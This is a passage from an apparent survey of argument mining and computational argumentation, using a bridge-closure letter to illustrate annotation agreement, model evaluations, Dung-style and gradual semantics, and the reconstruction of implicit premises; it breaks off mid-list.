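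A reader can often recognise a premise from its own sentence, but a link depends on two components and how they fit into the rest of the text. The number of possible links grows quickly, from 12 in the bridge letter to 210 in an essay with the average 15 components. Linking each component to its neighbour is also unreliable. Peldszus and Stede (2016), in *An Annotated Corpus of Argumentative Microtexts*, found that 44 per cent of the relations in their collection joined segments that were not next to each other, although most of the texts had only about five segments. For an early version of the essay collection, the figure was 63 per cent.

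Trained annotators agree very well on these microtexts. Three of them reached a kappa of 0.83 for the whole task, which covers each segment's role, its target and the kind of support or attack. However, the texts are unusually easy to analyse. Peldszus and Stede asked the writers to make every segment relevant to the question, then removed passages that strayed from it. They also divided the texts into segments, so the annotators did not have to find the components.

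People with little training agree much less. For *Ranking the annotators* (2013), Peldszus and Stede gave 26 students a five-minute introduction and about half an hour with the guidelines, then asked them to draw graphs of 23 five-segment texts. Kappa was 0.38 for the whole task and 0.49 for the choice of target. But the six students best at finding the central claim reached 0.69 for the whole task, so much of the disagreement came from differences in skill or effort.

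Students found it especially hard to distinguish undercuts from attacks on a statement. When one student labelled an opponent's objection as an undercut, another student did the same only 15 per cent of the time and labelled it as an attack on a statement 47 per cent of the time. Peldszus and Stede thought perfect agreement on this unlikely, because the choice often depends on interpretation. A program can't safely ignore undercuts, since they make up more than a third of the attacks in the microtexts. Writers often concede an objection and then explain why it doesn't count, much as the writer of the bridge letter does with the repair.

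Agreement between people also gives a rough ceiling for programs. Scoring the essay annotators against each other, as if one of them were a program, gives an F1 of 0.76 for finding linked pairs and 0.70 for spotting attacks. The essay parser described in the last section scored 0.59 and 0.41 when given the correct components. A rule that linked every component to the first one in its paragraph scored 0.50 for links, because most body paragraphs open with a claim. For links, the parser therefore closed about a third of the gap between that rule and human agreement.

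### One system, two very different results

Pirozelli and colleagues tested their system of prompts on 42 short arguments from a textbook by Marcus Sacrini, who had diagrammed each one. The system found the main conclusion in 92.5 per cent of them. Its F1 for components was 0.76, ignoring small differences in wording. Its accuracy on relations was 80.57 per cent, but this figure covers only arguments in which the system and the textbook shared at least two components. It therefore leaves out the cases where the system did worst at finding components. It also leaves out counterarguments and unstated premises.

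Two judges then rated the graphs from 1 to 3 on several criteria, and the averages ranged from 2.85 to 2.96. The average for undercuts was 2.90, but only eight arguments had any, and a graph that needed no undercut could also get full marks. If the other 34 arguments all scored 3, the eight with undercuts averaged about 2.5.

The second test used the student essays and a collection of medical abstracts and required exact matches. Pirozelli and colleagues ran their system once on plain text and once with the correct components supplied. They compared it with the joint neural model by Morio and colleagues, which had been trained on these collections and had to find the components itself. All scores below are F1.

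| Task | Prompted system, plain text | Prompted system, correct components | Trained model, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Essays:** finding components | 0.33 | supplied | 0.85 |
| Labelling components | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Finding links | 0.004 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Labelling relations (macro F1) | 0.002 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| **Medical abstracts:** finding components | 0.60 | supplied | 0.71 |
| Labelling components | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
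| Finding links | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Labelling relations (macro F1) | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

The prompted system got almost no links right when given only the plain text of the essays, scoring 0.004 on a scale of 0 to 1. A link counts only if the components at both ends match exactly, so one misplaced boundary can make several links wrong. When the system was given the correct components, its score rose to 0.23, still less than half the score of the trained model, which had the harder task of working from plain text.

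Pirozelli and colleagues report that their prompted system beat an earlier trained model by almost 12 points at finding links in the medical abstracts. But the prompted system was given the correct components, while the trained model had to find them. When both started from plain text, the prompted system scored 0.21 and the trained model 0.40. Even with the correct components, the prompted system had a lower macro F1 for labelling relations, which suggests it did worse on the rarer labels.

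Part of the difference comes from conventions that the trained model could learn but the prompted system could not. For example, the essays contain about two major claims each, usually one in the introduction and one in the conclusion. The researchers had to convert the prompted system's graphs into the essay labels, and they labelled only the component at the top of each graph as a major claim. A second statement of the same position therefore received the wrong label, however well the system had analysed it.

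The scores also come from a single set of graphs for each language model. Since the output varies between runs, another set might have scored noticeably higher or lower. This variation is also a problem for anyone who wants to reason with the output, because a model could extract different arguments from the same letter on different runs.

### Are the errors just other valid readings?

Pirozelli and colleagues argue that some of the apparent errors in the textbook test were valid alternatives, since the system often merged two sentences that the textbook had kept apart. They also rescored the components in the standard collections, accepting any stretch of text that was at least 60 per cent similar to the annotators' version. Under this looser rule, F1 was about 0.82 on the essays and 0.68 on the medical abstracts. So the system usually found roughly the right text but not its exact boundaries.

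Looser matching can hide important mistakes, though. Suppose a program merges two components of the bridge letter into "the cracks were repaired in spring, but nobody has inspected the repair". A common similarity measure doubles the number of shared characters and divides by the total number in both texts. By that measure, the merged component is about 65 per cent similar to "the cracks were repaired in spring", so a 60 per cent threshold would accept it. But in a graph with this merged component, the missing inspection can't appear as an objection to relying on the repair.

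Boundaries also don't explain why the system identified links poorly in the essays. Even when given the correct components, it had an F1 of 0.23 for links, while human annotators scored against each other reached 0.76. The two scores come from different set-ups, so the exact gap isn't meaningful. But the system should have scored much closer to the annotators if most of its errors were readings that a careful annotator might share.

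A more direct check is to have someone re-examine the disagreements. Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* for a simpler task, in which language models labelled single sentences as for a position, against it or not an argument. GPT-5.2 disagreed with the original annotators on 442 sentences about abortion. An annotator working with the researchers relabelled them all and judged 205 (46 per cent) to be borderline, but sided with the model on only 87. The model's answer still counted as wrong on the other 355 (80 per cent).

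If the model was right in a fifth of the disagreements, its accuracy on these sentences was about 82 per cent rather than 78. The pilot was small, with one annotator and one topic. It also left out the sentences on which the model and the original annotators agreed, and some of those shared answers may be wrong. Reasonable disagreement may be more common over links than over single sentences, given how often the essay annotators disagreed about links. Still, the pilot suggests that ambiguity accounts for only part of the error rate.

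### Training on one collection, testing on another

A program that does well on student essays may have learned something about arguments in general, or only something about student essays. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) tested for this difference using 17 collections of English text, including medical abstracts, Wikipedia articles, presidential debates and tweets. The task was to decide whether a sentence was argumentative. They took 1,700 sentences from each collection, half of them argumentative, so guessing would give a macro F1 of about 0.5.

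They trained four models on each collection and tested them on all 17. All four were encoder models, which turn text into numbers for a classifier and are much smaller than today's large language models. Three, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, are standard choices in argument mining. The fourth, WRAP, had extra training meant to help it recognise arguments on any topic.

When the training and test sentences came from the same collection, the best scores averaged 0.79. When they came from different collections, 97 per cent of the scores were below that average, 62 per cent were below 0.65, and 8 per cent were below 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

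The figure of 97 per cent makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because some collections are hard even for models trained on them. The best score on a set of discussions between Wikipedia editors was only 0.65, so a model trained elsewhere could match it and still fall below the average. It is more informative to compare results on the same test collection. Feger and colleagues also trained the models on 16 collections together and tested them on the one left out:

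| Test collection | Best score when trained on it | Best score when trained on the other 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Medical abstracts | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Company earnings calls | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Comparisons of products and software | 0.84 | 0.66 |

All 17 collections show a drop, though its size varies widely. Training on many collections helped a little, with WRAP averaging 0.66, compared with 0.61 when it trained on one collection at a time. Some individual transfers also worked well. BERT scored 0.82 on the medical abstracts after training on scientific texts about sustainable development, some of which came from the same medical database.

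### What the models had learned

A likely cause of the drops is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a clue that goes with the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. Suppose that in a set of letters about bridges, most argumentative sentences mention cracks or repairs, while background sentences mention dates and street names. A model could score well on these letters by learning which words go with which label, but it would then fail on letters about school uniforms.

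Feger and colleagues found that sentences with and without arguments were almost identical in measures such as length and the mix of nouns and verbs. The vocabularies of the two groups differed mainly in content words, the words that show what a sentence is about, so a program could use those words as clues to which sentences contained arguments.

To see which words the models relied on, the researchers deleted all function words, discourse markers and punctuation, which made up about half of each sentence. The bridge letter's second sentence would shrink to something like "city close engineers found cracks supports", without the "should" and "because" that mark it as an argument. If the models depended on such words, their scores should have fallen sharply. Across all combinations of training and test collections, the average score fell by 0.05 for WRAP, by no more than 0.02 for BERT and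 DistilBERT, and not at all for RoBERTa.

Those small drops are weak evidence by themselves, because the averages were already so low that they had little room to fall. The results within single collections are stronger evidence. The best score fell only from 0.89 to 0.87 on the medical abstracts, and from 0.79 to 0.78 on UKP, a widely used collection that covers eight controversial topics. The models could therefore score almost as well without the words that usually signal reasoning. Since they also did badly on other collections, the most natural explanation is that they had mostly learned about topics.

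The deletion test can also detect the opposite, as it did in one collection whose labels depend on five markers of argument, including "if", "so" and "but". After the deletion, the best score fell from 0.96 to 0.59.

However, relying on content words is not always a shortcut. Many people could guess that "city close engineers found cracks supports" came from an argument. Some arguments have no "because" or "therefore", so they can be recognised only by their content. Feger and colleagues assumed such arguments were rare in their data and did not test them separately.

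The collections also define arguments differently. Most label claims, while UKP labels evidence or reasoning that bears on a topic. "Engineers found cracks in two of its supports" might count as argumentative in UKP but not in a collection that labels only claims. Even a model that had learned one definition perfectly would score lower when tested on the other. The low transfer scores therefore reflect two problems. Better training can fix only one of them, because resolving the differences in definition would require researchers to agree on what they want programs to find.

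The study also tests only a small part of argument mining. The models did not have to find the boundaries of components, link them or tell support from attack. The results also do not show how well a much larger language model would do.

### Results for large language models

Recent work with larger models covers different stages of mining, so the scores are not directly comparable. Elguendouze and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models could find and label components in plain text. Their best model for the essays, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, had a macro F1 of 0.893, slightly above the 0.886 that people reached when scored against each other.

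The researchers warn against concluding that the model is better than people, and the scoring gives further reason for caution. When the model changed a word while copying the text, the main scoring method left out the words that no longer lined up. A method that recovered most of these words gave a score of 0.845, below both the human figure and the 0.867 that the much older essay parser reached. However, the figures for people and the parser measure only how well they found the boundaries, while the newer model also had to tell claims from premises.

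Scores were lower on less orderly text. Llama 3 reached 0.71 on transcripts of presidential debates and 0.56 on online comments about education, even though it was trained on each of these collections. The comments are informal, but a lack of training data may also explain part of the low score, since the collection has only 733 components. A model trained on all three collections and tested on a mixture of them scored 0.77. This is encouraging for a program meant to handle several kinds of text, although the test included only kinds used in training. Without fine-tuning, the models generally scored below 0.23.

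Pietroń and colleagues tested larger models without training them on the collections. On UKP, GPT-5.2 classified texts as for, against or no argument correctly 78.0 per cent of the time. On Args.me, a collection from debate websites, it was right 91.9 per cent of the time, but every text there was an argument, so the model only had to choose a side. The models did not have to find components in a longer text or link them.

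These are large improvements on older methods. On UKP, GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.77, while a BERT classifier from earlier work had 0.58. Combining the answers to four differently worded prompts raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 80.4 per cent, and that of gpt-oss-120b, a smaller model that anyone can download, from 77.2 to 82.1 per cent. The larger models that the researchers could run themselves were also fairly consistent. Their answers to three runs of the same prompt usually agreed with a kappa above 0.8. Labelling one sentence therefore seems much more stable than drawing a whole graph.

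These models were not trained on UKP, so they could not have learned its shortcuts the way the encoder models did. However, both collections had been public for years, so some of their sentences may have been in the models' general training data.

The errors also suggest that the topic still influences the models' answers. The most common mistake was to label a neutral sentence as an argument, and whether the models labelled it as for or against depended on the topic. On the death penalty, 43 per cent of the errors by the three best models were neutral sentences labelled as opposing it. On marijuana, the most common error was to label neutral sentences as supporting legalisation. Pietroń and colleagues suspect that the models associate each topic with the position people most often take on it. If so, this is another topic shortcut, but one learned from general training rather than from one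 annotated collection.

About 2,000 errors came from models treating a factual statement as neutral when the writer was using it as a reason. In one example, a model labelled a finding about pupils' self-perception as neutral, although it counted against school uniforms. "Engineers found cracks" in the bridge letter is the same kind of premise. GPT-5.2 rarely made this mistake, while gpt-oss-120b made it often.

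The largest group of errors, almost 6,900, involved sentences with contrasting words such as "but" or "although". In one, the speaker declared support for gun rights but then called for action to keep guns out of the wrong hands, and the model gave too much weight to the first half. The bridge letter has the same form where its writer admits that the cracks were repaired but adds that nobody has inspected the repair. Contrasting words are common in arguments generally, so the number of errors doesn't prove that contrast caused them.

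The transfer problem seems to be smaller for large language models when they label single sentences, but it remains open for whole graphs. The closest evidence comes from Pirozelli and colleagues, whose system had no training on any of the collections. It did well on the textbook arguments and badly on the essays. It may be unable to handle longer and less tidy texts, or it may draw reasonable graphs that don't follow the essay annotators' conventions.

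A better test would be to give a model the annotators' instructions and have it produce complete graphs of texts from several unfamiliar collections. Judges could then compare its links with those of trained annotators without knowing which links were the model's. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are no longer among the strongest models, so current ones may well do better than these results suggest.

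## How can a machine compute what follows from an argument graph?

To work out whether the case for closure withstands the objection about the repair, a machine needs more than a correct graph of the bridge letter. It also needs an acceptability semantics, a rule for deciding which arguments to accept, given the attacks among them.

Most of these rules build on the model in Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung wanted to give a precise account of an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best." In his example, A and B, whose countries are at war, argue about who is blocking negotiations. A blames B's government for not recognising A's. B replies that A's government doesn't recognise B's either. A then calls B's government terrorist, which would justify not recognising it. If the exchange stops there, A has won.

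### Dung's framework

An argumentation framework in Dung's sense has two parts: a set of arguments, and a list of which arguments attack which. What the arguments say plays no role in the calculation. The bridge letter contains three:

- A: Engineers found cracks in two supports, so the city should close the bridge.
- B: The cracks were repaired in spring, so the engineers' finding is no longer a good reason to close it.
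- C: Nobody has inspected the repair, so the repair is not a good reason to set the finding aside.

C attacks B, and B attacks A.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks another or itself. It defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. For example, the set {C} defends A, because C attacks B. A set that is conflict-free and defends all its members is admissible. Dung defines several ways of choosing among such sets, and three of them are especially common:

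- The grounded set is the most cautious. A program starts with the empty set, finds every argument that the current set defends, and repeats this until nothing changes.
- A preferred set is an admissible set that is as large as possible, so that adding any more arguments would make it inadmissible.
- A stable set is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

If F(S) stands for all the arguments that a set S defends, the grounded calculation for the letter takes three steps:

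F(∅) = {C}

F({C}) = {A, C}

F({A, C}) = {A, C}

Nothing attacks C, so it is accepted in the first step. A is added in the second step because C defends it, and the third step changes nothing. The missing inspection and the case for closing the bridge are therefore accepted, and the argument from the repair is rejected. The preferred and stable rules give the same answer. Dung proved that they always agree with the grounded rule when every chain of attacks ends.

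They can disagree when arguments attack each other. For example, we can add argument D, that the city should keep the bridge open because ambulances have no other way across. A and D attack each other, and no other argument defends either one. The grounded set is now just {C}, which leaves the closure undecided. There are two preferred sets, {A, C} and {C, D}, and both are stable. A program could take the cautious option of accepting only the arguments that appear in both preferred sets, or it could accept any argument that appears in either.

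Sometimes no stable set exists. Suppose three inspection firms each argue that the next firm's reports are worthless, with the third firm attacking the first. Accepting any one argument leaves its attacker unanswered, so the grounded set and the only preferred set are empty. Dung compared such cases to a love triangle in which no arrangement of marriages would last, and did not regard them as a fault in the model. A program should be able to report that a dispute has no settled answer.

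Dung also accepted that nobody can prove a theory of this kind correct and that only convincing examples can support it. A solver can therefore apply the definitions correctly and still reach a verdict that a careful reader would reject. For instance, all three rules accept C because nothing attacks it, although the letter gives no evidence that nobody inspected the repair. *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* (Müller, Vesic and Yun, 2026) proposes semantics that let someone reject an argument simply because they doubt a premise that nothing supports. A council member who doubted C could then no longer accept the case for closure, because nothing else in the letter counters B.

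### What a mined graph lacks

This calculation required a person to first turn the letter into A, B and C. The points in Dung's model are whole arguments, not the single statements of a mined graph. The model also cannot represent support arrows or undercuts that end on another arrow.

Ignoring these differences can produce absurd results. Suppose a shorter letter ends with the repair and never mentions an inspection. A mining program records the repair as an attack on the engineers' finding, and a solver treats every statement as an argument and drops the support arrow. The solver then accepts the repair and rejects the finding. It also accepts the closure, because no attack arrow points at it, even though the finding was the only reason for the closure.

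The direction of the arrows causes another problem. Mined graphs usually run from reasons to the main claim, so the statement about ambulances would attack the closure and nothing would attack it back. Pirozelli and colleagues normally rule out loops. By Dung's theorem, a finite graph without loops always has a single verdict, which here is to reject the closure. Yet A and D contradict each other, and the letter gives no reason to prefer either. The single verdict results from the way the program draws graphs, and any unanswered objection will win.

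### What does a support arrow mean?

The most direct fix is to add supports to the model. A bipolar argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments, a set of attacks and a set of supports, but someone still has to define what a support does. According to *Extension-based Semantics of Abstract Dialectical Frameworks* (2014), supports in the original version had no effect on whether an argument was acceptable.

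*Cyclic Supports in Recursive Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2024) describes two later interpretations of support. If support is necessary, an argument can stand only if its supporter stands. If support is deductive, an argument must stand whenever its supporter does. A program can apply either interpretation by turning supports into extra attacks, as *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) describes, and then using an ordinary solver.

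Necessary support corrects the result for the shorter letter, because an attack on the finding now also counts as an attack on the closure, and both are defeated. But suppose the letter gives a second reason for the closure, that a new bridge upstream can carry all the traffic. If both supports are necessary, refuting either reason defeats the closure, even if the other is unchallenged.

Deductive support fails in the opposite direction. If a reader who accepts the finding must also accept the closure, then a reader who rejects the closure must also reject the finding. The need to keep a route open for ambulances would then be a reason to deny that engineers found cracks.

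An ordinary reason fits neither interpretation, because it makes a claim more credible but is neither sufficient nor necessary for it. The label "support" in a mined graph doesn't show which interpretation a solver should use, and the right one may differ between arrows.

Linked premises give little support on their own, so Müller and colleagues let a set of arguments support another argument jointly. *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* (2026) also uses joint support, but only for steps in which the premises guarantee the conclusion. For example, "Engineers found cracks in two supports" and "a bridge with cracked supports is unsafe" could jointly support "this bridge is unsafe". Going on to conclude that the bridge should be closed would need a weaker kind of support.

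### Building arguments from premises and rules

ASPIC+ puts the support inside the arguments. In *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, Modgil and Prakken (2013) explain that a user supplies premises and inference rules, which the system chains into arguments. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion if its premises are true. A defeasible rule only creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, so other arguments can attack that conclusion or the use of the rule in a particular case. Defeasible rules have names, so the conclusion of an argument can be that a particular rule does not apply. An undercut is an ordinary argument with such a conclusion, so the graph doesn't need arrows that point to other arrows.

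The bridge letter needs three premises and three defeasible rules:

- r1: If engineers found cracks, presume that the city should close the bridge.
- r2: If the cracks were repaired, presume that r1 does not apply.
- r3: If nobody has inspected the repair, presume that r2 does not apply.

ASPIC+ also counts each premise as a small argument, so there are six arguments in all.

| Argument | Attacked by | Result |
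|---|---|---|
| Engineers found cracks | nothing | stands |
| The cracks were repaired | nothing | stands |
| Nobody has inspected the repair | nothing | stands |
| Cracks, so close the bridge (r1) | the argument that uses r2 | stands |
| Repaired, so r1 does not apply (r2) | the argument that uses r3 | falls |
| Not inspected, so r2 does not apply (r3) | nothing | stands |

The solver accepts both the closure and the statement that the cracks were repaired. It rejects only the step from the repair to dismissing the finding, which matches the letter. If the graph allowed attacks only on statements, the solver would have to reject the statement that the cracks were repaired.

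Finding the inference rules is difficult. Bhattacharjee and Anand (2025), in *AKReF*, turned one of the annotated student essays into a graph of this kind. The essay annotations contain no inference rules, so they proposed identifying rules by words such as "because" and "therefore" or, where there is no such word, by the punctuation at the end of the previous sentence. These signs may show that a writer has drawn an inference, but not what would make an exception to it.

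The essay defends the worldwide use of English. It concedes that the spread of English is destroying national cultures, then calls that objection short-sighted. The argument has the same structure as the bridge letter, and the calculation again shows the main claim as accepted and the objection as rejected. Because the example started from human annotations, it tests the conversion but not a mining program.

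### Ranking arguments

Both attacks in the bridge letter are undercuts, so ranking the arguments doesn't change the result. The ambulance argument and the case for closure contradict each other's conclusions, so ranking them can matter. If one ranks higher, only its attack succeeds. If they rank equally, both attacks succeed and the grounded rule leaves the closure undecided.

Bhattacharjee and Anand ranked the essay's rules themselves. ASPIC+ leaves the ranking to the user. Modgil and Prakken suggest that a user could rank premises by the reliability of the witness or sensor behind them, and rules by their statistical strength, how recent they are, or legal precedence. Someone writing to a council might mention that a finding came from engineers, but will rarely compare the strength of that finding with the needs of ambulance crews.

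Even a complete ranking of premises and rules may not settle a dispute, because someone still has to decide how to compare arguments that contain several of them. Modgil and Prakken give the example of a professor who snores in a library. Snoring counts as misbehaviour, and the library may deny access to people who misbehave, but another rule gives professors access. Suppose the rule denying access ranks highest, the rule about professors second, and the rule about snoring lowest. Suppose also that we are less certain that this person snores than that they are a professor.

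One method, called last link, compares only the final rule in each argument, so the library may shut the professor out. Another, called weakest link, compares the least secure parts of each argument. The argument for shutting the professor out depends on the lowest-ranked rule and the less certain premise, so under this method the professor keeps access.

Modgil and Prakken then give another example with the same structure. A person was born in Scotland and loves fitness. People born in Scotland are presumably Scottish, and Scots presumably like whisky, but fitness lovers presumably don't. With the same ranking, the last-link principle leads to the conclusion that this person likes whisky, while the weakest-link principle leads to the opposite conclusion.

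Some researchers prefer last link for the library example, since the real conflict is between two rules about access. Weakest link seems better for the whisky example, because doubt about an early step should carry through to the conclusion. A solver would therefore need to know whether a rule is a norm or a generalisation about facts, which a support arrow doesn't show. The bridge letter involves both, with a generalisation about whether a repair makes cracked supports safe and a norm about whether the city should close an unsafe bridge.

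### Strengths in place of verdicts

A gradual semantics gives each argument a strength, usually from 0 to 1, instead of accepting or rejecting it. Every argument starts with a base score, its strength before the program considers any other argument. Supporters raise that strength and attackers lower it. Support can therefore affect an argument's strength without being necessary or deductive.

One widely used rule is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, state its formulas. If an argument has attackers with strengths v₁ to vₙ, their combined strength is:

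a = 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)

The same formula, applied to the supporters, gives their combined strength s. With no attackers, a is 0, and with no supporters, s is 0. For an argument with base score b, the final strength is:

b − b × (a − s), if a is at least as large as s

b + (1 − b) × (s − a), if s is larger

If the attackers are stronger overall, they remove part of the base score. If the supporters are stronger, they close part of the gap between the base score and 1.

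DF-QuAD has no attacks on arrows, so the letter's undercuts have to become attacks on statements. Let the missing inspection (4) attack the repair (3), the repair attack the finding (2), and the finding support the closure (1). Give every statement a base score of 0.5. The program starts with statement 4, which nothing attacks or supports:

- Statement 4: 0.5
- Statement 3: 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
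- Statement 2: 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375
- Statement 1: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.6875

The closure ends up stronger than it started, in line with Dung's verdict. But the repair still weakens it somewhat, since the closure would have had a strength of 0.75 if the letter had stopped after the engineers' finding. Here a defeated objection keeps some of its force, which it would not in Dung's model. That seems reasonable if a reader is unsure whether the missing inspection fully answers the point about the repair.

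The value of 0.375 makes sense only as a measure of how good a reason the finding is for closing the bridge. The repair gives no reason to doubt that engineers found cracks, so a program would be wrong to report the value as the credibility of the finding.

### One graph, several answers

DF-QuAD is one of many gradual semantics. Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018) show in *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* that the gradual semantics in the literature work in two steps. An aggregation function combines an argument's attackers and supporters into one number, and an influence function uses that number to adjust the argument's base score. Each step can be done in several ways, and Mossakowski and Neuhaus think it unlikely that everyone will agree on one combination.

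In *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) compare several rules for calculating an argument's strength, using a small debate about AI and jobs. The main argument has a base score of 0.5, one attacker with a strength of 0.9, and two supporters with strengths of 0.1 and 0.2. Its final strength is 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under a rule called quadratic energy, and 0.41 under an Euler-based rule. The last two rules both add up the supporters' strengths and subtract the attackers', but they adjust the base score differently.

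Applied to the bridge letter with every base score at 0.5, their formulas give these results:

| Statement | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Euler-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has inspected the repair | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The cracks were repaired | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Engineers found cracks | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| The city should close the bridge | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

All three give the closure a strength above its base score. But a program that required a strength of 0.6 before recommending a closure would recommend this one only if it used DF-QuAD.

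Each rule also gives odd results in some cases. Under DF-QuAD, an argument with a base score of 1 drops to 0 if it has one attacker of strength 1. Adding a second such attacker and one supporter of strength 1 returns it to 1, even though the attackers outnumber the supporter. Quadratic energy avoids that jump, but it uses only the difference in total strength between the two sides. Two full-strength attackers with no supporters therefore have the same effect as 102 attackers against 100 supporters, though the second case looks much closer to an even debate. Alfano and colleagues propose new rules to avoid such results.

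Loops raise a separate problem, because a program has to keep recalculating the strengths, which may never settle. In a graph without loops, it can calculate each strength once, starting from the arguments that nothing attacks or supports. Mossakowski and Neuhaus prove that for any well-behaved semantics of this two-step kind that adds up strengths as quadratic energy does, there are graphs on which the strengths don't settle. They also construct other semantics under which the strengths always settle.

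### Graphs with missing parts

Writers leave out many premises, and a semantics that requires complete arguments can discard much of what they wrote. *A Methodology for Incompleteness-Tolerant and Modular Gradual Semantics for Argumentative Statement Graphs* (Rago, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with graphs in which each node is an argument made up of premises and a claim. An argument supports another if its claim is one of the other's premises, and attacks it if its claim negates one of those premises.

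Their method evaluates each premise of an argument separately. If an argument has weight w and n premises, each premise starts with the nth root of w. The program then applies DF-QuAD, or another gradual semantics, to the support and attacks that each premise receives, and multiplies the results. Because of the root, an argument with no supporters or attackers keeps its original weight.

In their example, an argument that people are causing climate change has a weight of 0.8. Its two premises, that carbon dioxide emissions are rising and that global temperatures are rising, each start at about 0.89. A fact with a weight of 0.9 supports the emissions premise, and a fact with a weight of 0.6 supports the temperature premise. The emissions premise also faces an objection, with a weight of 0.7, that the carbon dioxide measurements are unreliable. The emissions premise ends at about 0.92, the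 temperature premise at about 0.96, and the whole argument at 0.877.

An earlier method multiplies the weights of the argument and its supporting facts, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.432. It ignores the objection because nothing in the graph supports the claim that the measurements are unreliable. Under the new method, the objection keeps its weight of 0.7 and lowers the result. This suits mined text better, because few objections there come with full evidence, but it also lets a baseless objection distort the result if somebody gives it a high weight.

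The result can also depend on how many steps an argument has. Rago and colleagues add a version that reasons from emissions to extreme weather, and then from extreme weather and rising temperatures to the same conclusion. Its strength is 0.957, because the extra step happens to cancel the effect of the objection about measurements. They argue that such differences can be appropriate when modelling how people argue, but the differences are a concern for mined graphs, where the number of steps depends partly on how a program divides the text.

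The method does not yet cover graphs with loops. It also allows attacks only on premises, so to include the repair in the bridge letter, someone would first have to add the unstated premise that the cracks are still there.

### Where do the base scores come from?

Rago and colleagues suggest that a weight could reflect the authority of a source, the credibility of a premise or the importance of a goal, but they leave learning the weights to other work. Mossakowski and Neuhaus mention search results and votes as possible sources of weights. For example, if people vote on arguments on a website, a program could subtract the votes against an argument from the votes for it and divide by the total number of votes. The result measures popularity, which may help summarise a debate but is a poor guide to whether cracked supports are dangerous. In Freedman and colleagues' system, a language model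 writes the arguments and assigns their base scores.

Giving everything the same base score of 0.5 is not neutral, because it puts the closure halfway to full acceptance before the letter has given any reason for it. Someone could reasonably hold that a proposal to close a bridge deserves no credit until there is a reason for it, and give it a base score of 0. DF-QuAD would then give the closure a strength of 0.375, with every other number and arrow unchanged.

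Freedman and colleagues count a claim as true if its strength is above 0.5, a threshold they chose without tuning. A program using the same threshold to decide about the bridge would favour closure at a base score of 0.5 and reject it at any base score below 0.2.

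## How can a system supply the premises that people leave out?

The ASPIC+ calculation for the bridge letter used three inference rules that the letter does not contain. The writer never states that cracked supports make a bridge unsafe, or that a city should close unsafe bridges. A person had to supply the rules connecting the finding to the closure before a solver could use either, and an autonomous system would have to supply them itself.

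In formal logic, premises entail a claim if the claim must be true whenever the premises are. Let c stand for "engineers found cracks in two supports", u for "the bridge is unsafe" and k for "the city should close the bridge". Nothing about k follows from c, because to a solver they are unrelated symbols. The argument only works with two more premises:

c, c → u and u → k together entail k

Missing premises can also hide attacks. Hunter's *Real Arguments are Approximate Arguments* (2007) uses a logic in which one argument attacks another only if its claim contradicts the other's premises. So the objection about the repair doesn't count as an attack until a program adds the writer's assumption that the cracks are still there.

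### Looking up the missing premise

Hunter treats recovering missing premises as abduction, or reasoning backwards from a claim to the assumptions that would justify it. The speaker and the listener each have a store of formulas, and each rates every formula in their store from 0 to 1 by how confident they are that both of them share it. The speaker leaves out any premise rated above a threshold. The listener then searches their own store for premises that would make the argument valid and consistent, preferring those rated highest.

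The two stores may not match. Suppose the letter's writer has in mind a by-law that requires the city to close any bridge with cracks, and assumes that everyone knows about it. The missing premise is then c → k. A council member who has never heard of the by-law rates that premise low but rates c → u and u → k high, and so will reconstruct a valid argument about safety instead of the one the writer intended. Hunter proves that the intended argument will be among the reconstructions if both stores are identical and each formula in them is either fully shared or not shared at all. Even then, other reconstructions may fit equally well.

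Somebody also has to fill the store, and researchers in this tradition mostly assume that the necessary formulas are already there. A general collection of common-sense knowledge might include the fact that cracks weaken structures, but Ben-Naim, David and Hunter (2024) point out in *Understanding Enthymemes in Argument Maps* that people also rely on knowledge few others have, as when two old friends allude to something that happened to them years ago. The letter's writer might rely on what every resident remembers about another local bridge.

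A larger store of premises does not solve the problem by itself. In *Elucidating Arguments Maps in Propositional Logic* (Ben-Naim, David and Hunter, 2026), a system repairs arguments by adding or deleting premises and by strengthening or weakening claims. It can't repair anything if its store is empty. But if the store contains every possible formula, these steps can turn any argument into any other, so a good argument can become nonsense. This risk matters more now that language models can write a sentence to connect almost any two statements.

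### Writing the missing premise

Feng and Hunter replaced the store with a language model in two papers from 2026. The March paper is *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, and the August paper is *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*. Both use nearly the same pipeline. Given the premise "engineers found cracks" and the claim "the bridge is unsafe", it would work like this:

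1. A language model, DeepSeek v3.2, writes one or more sentences to connect the premise to the claim, such as "cracked supports make a bridge unsafe".
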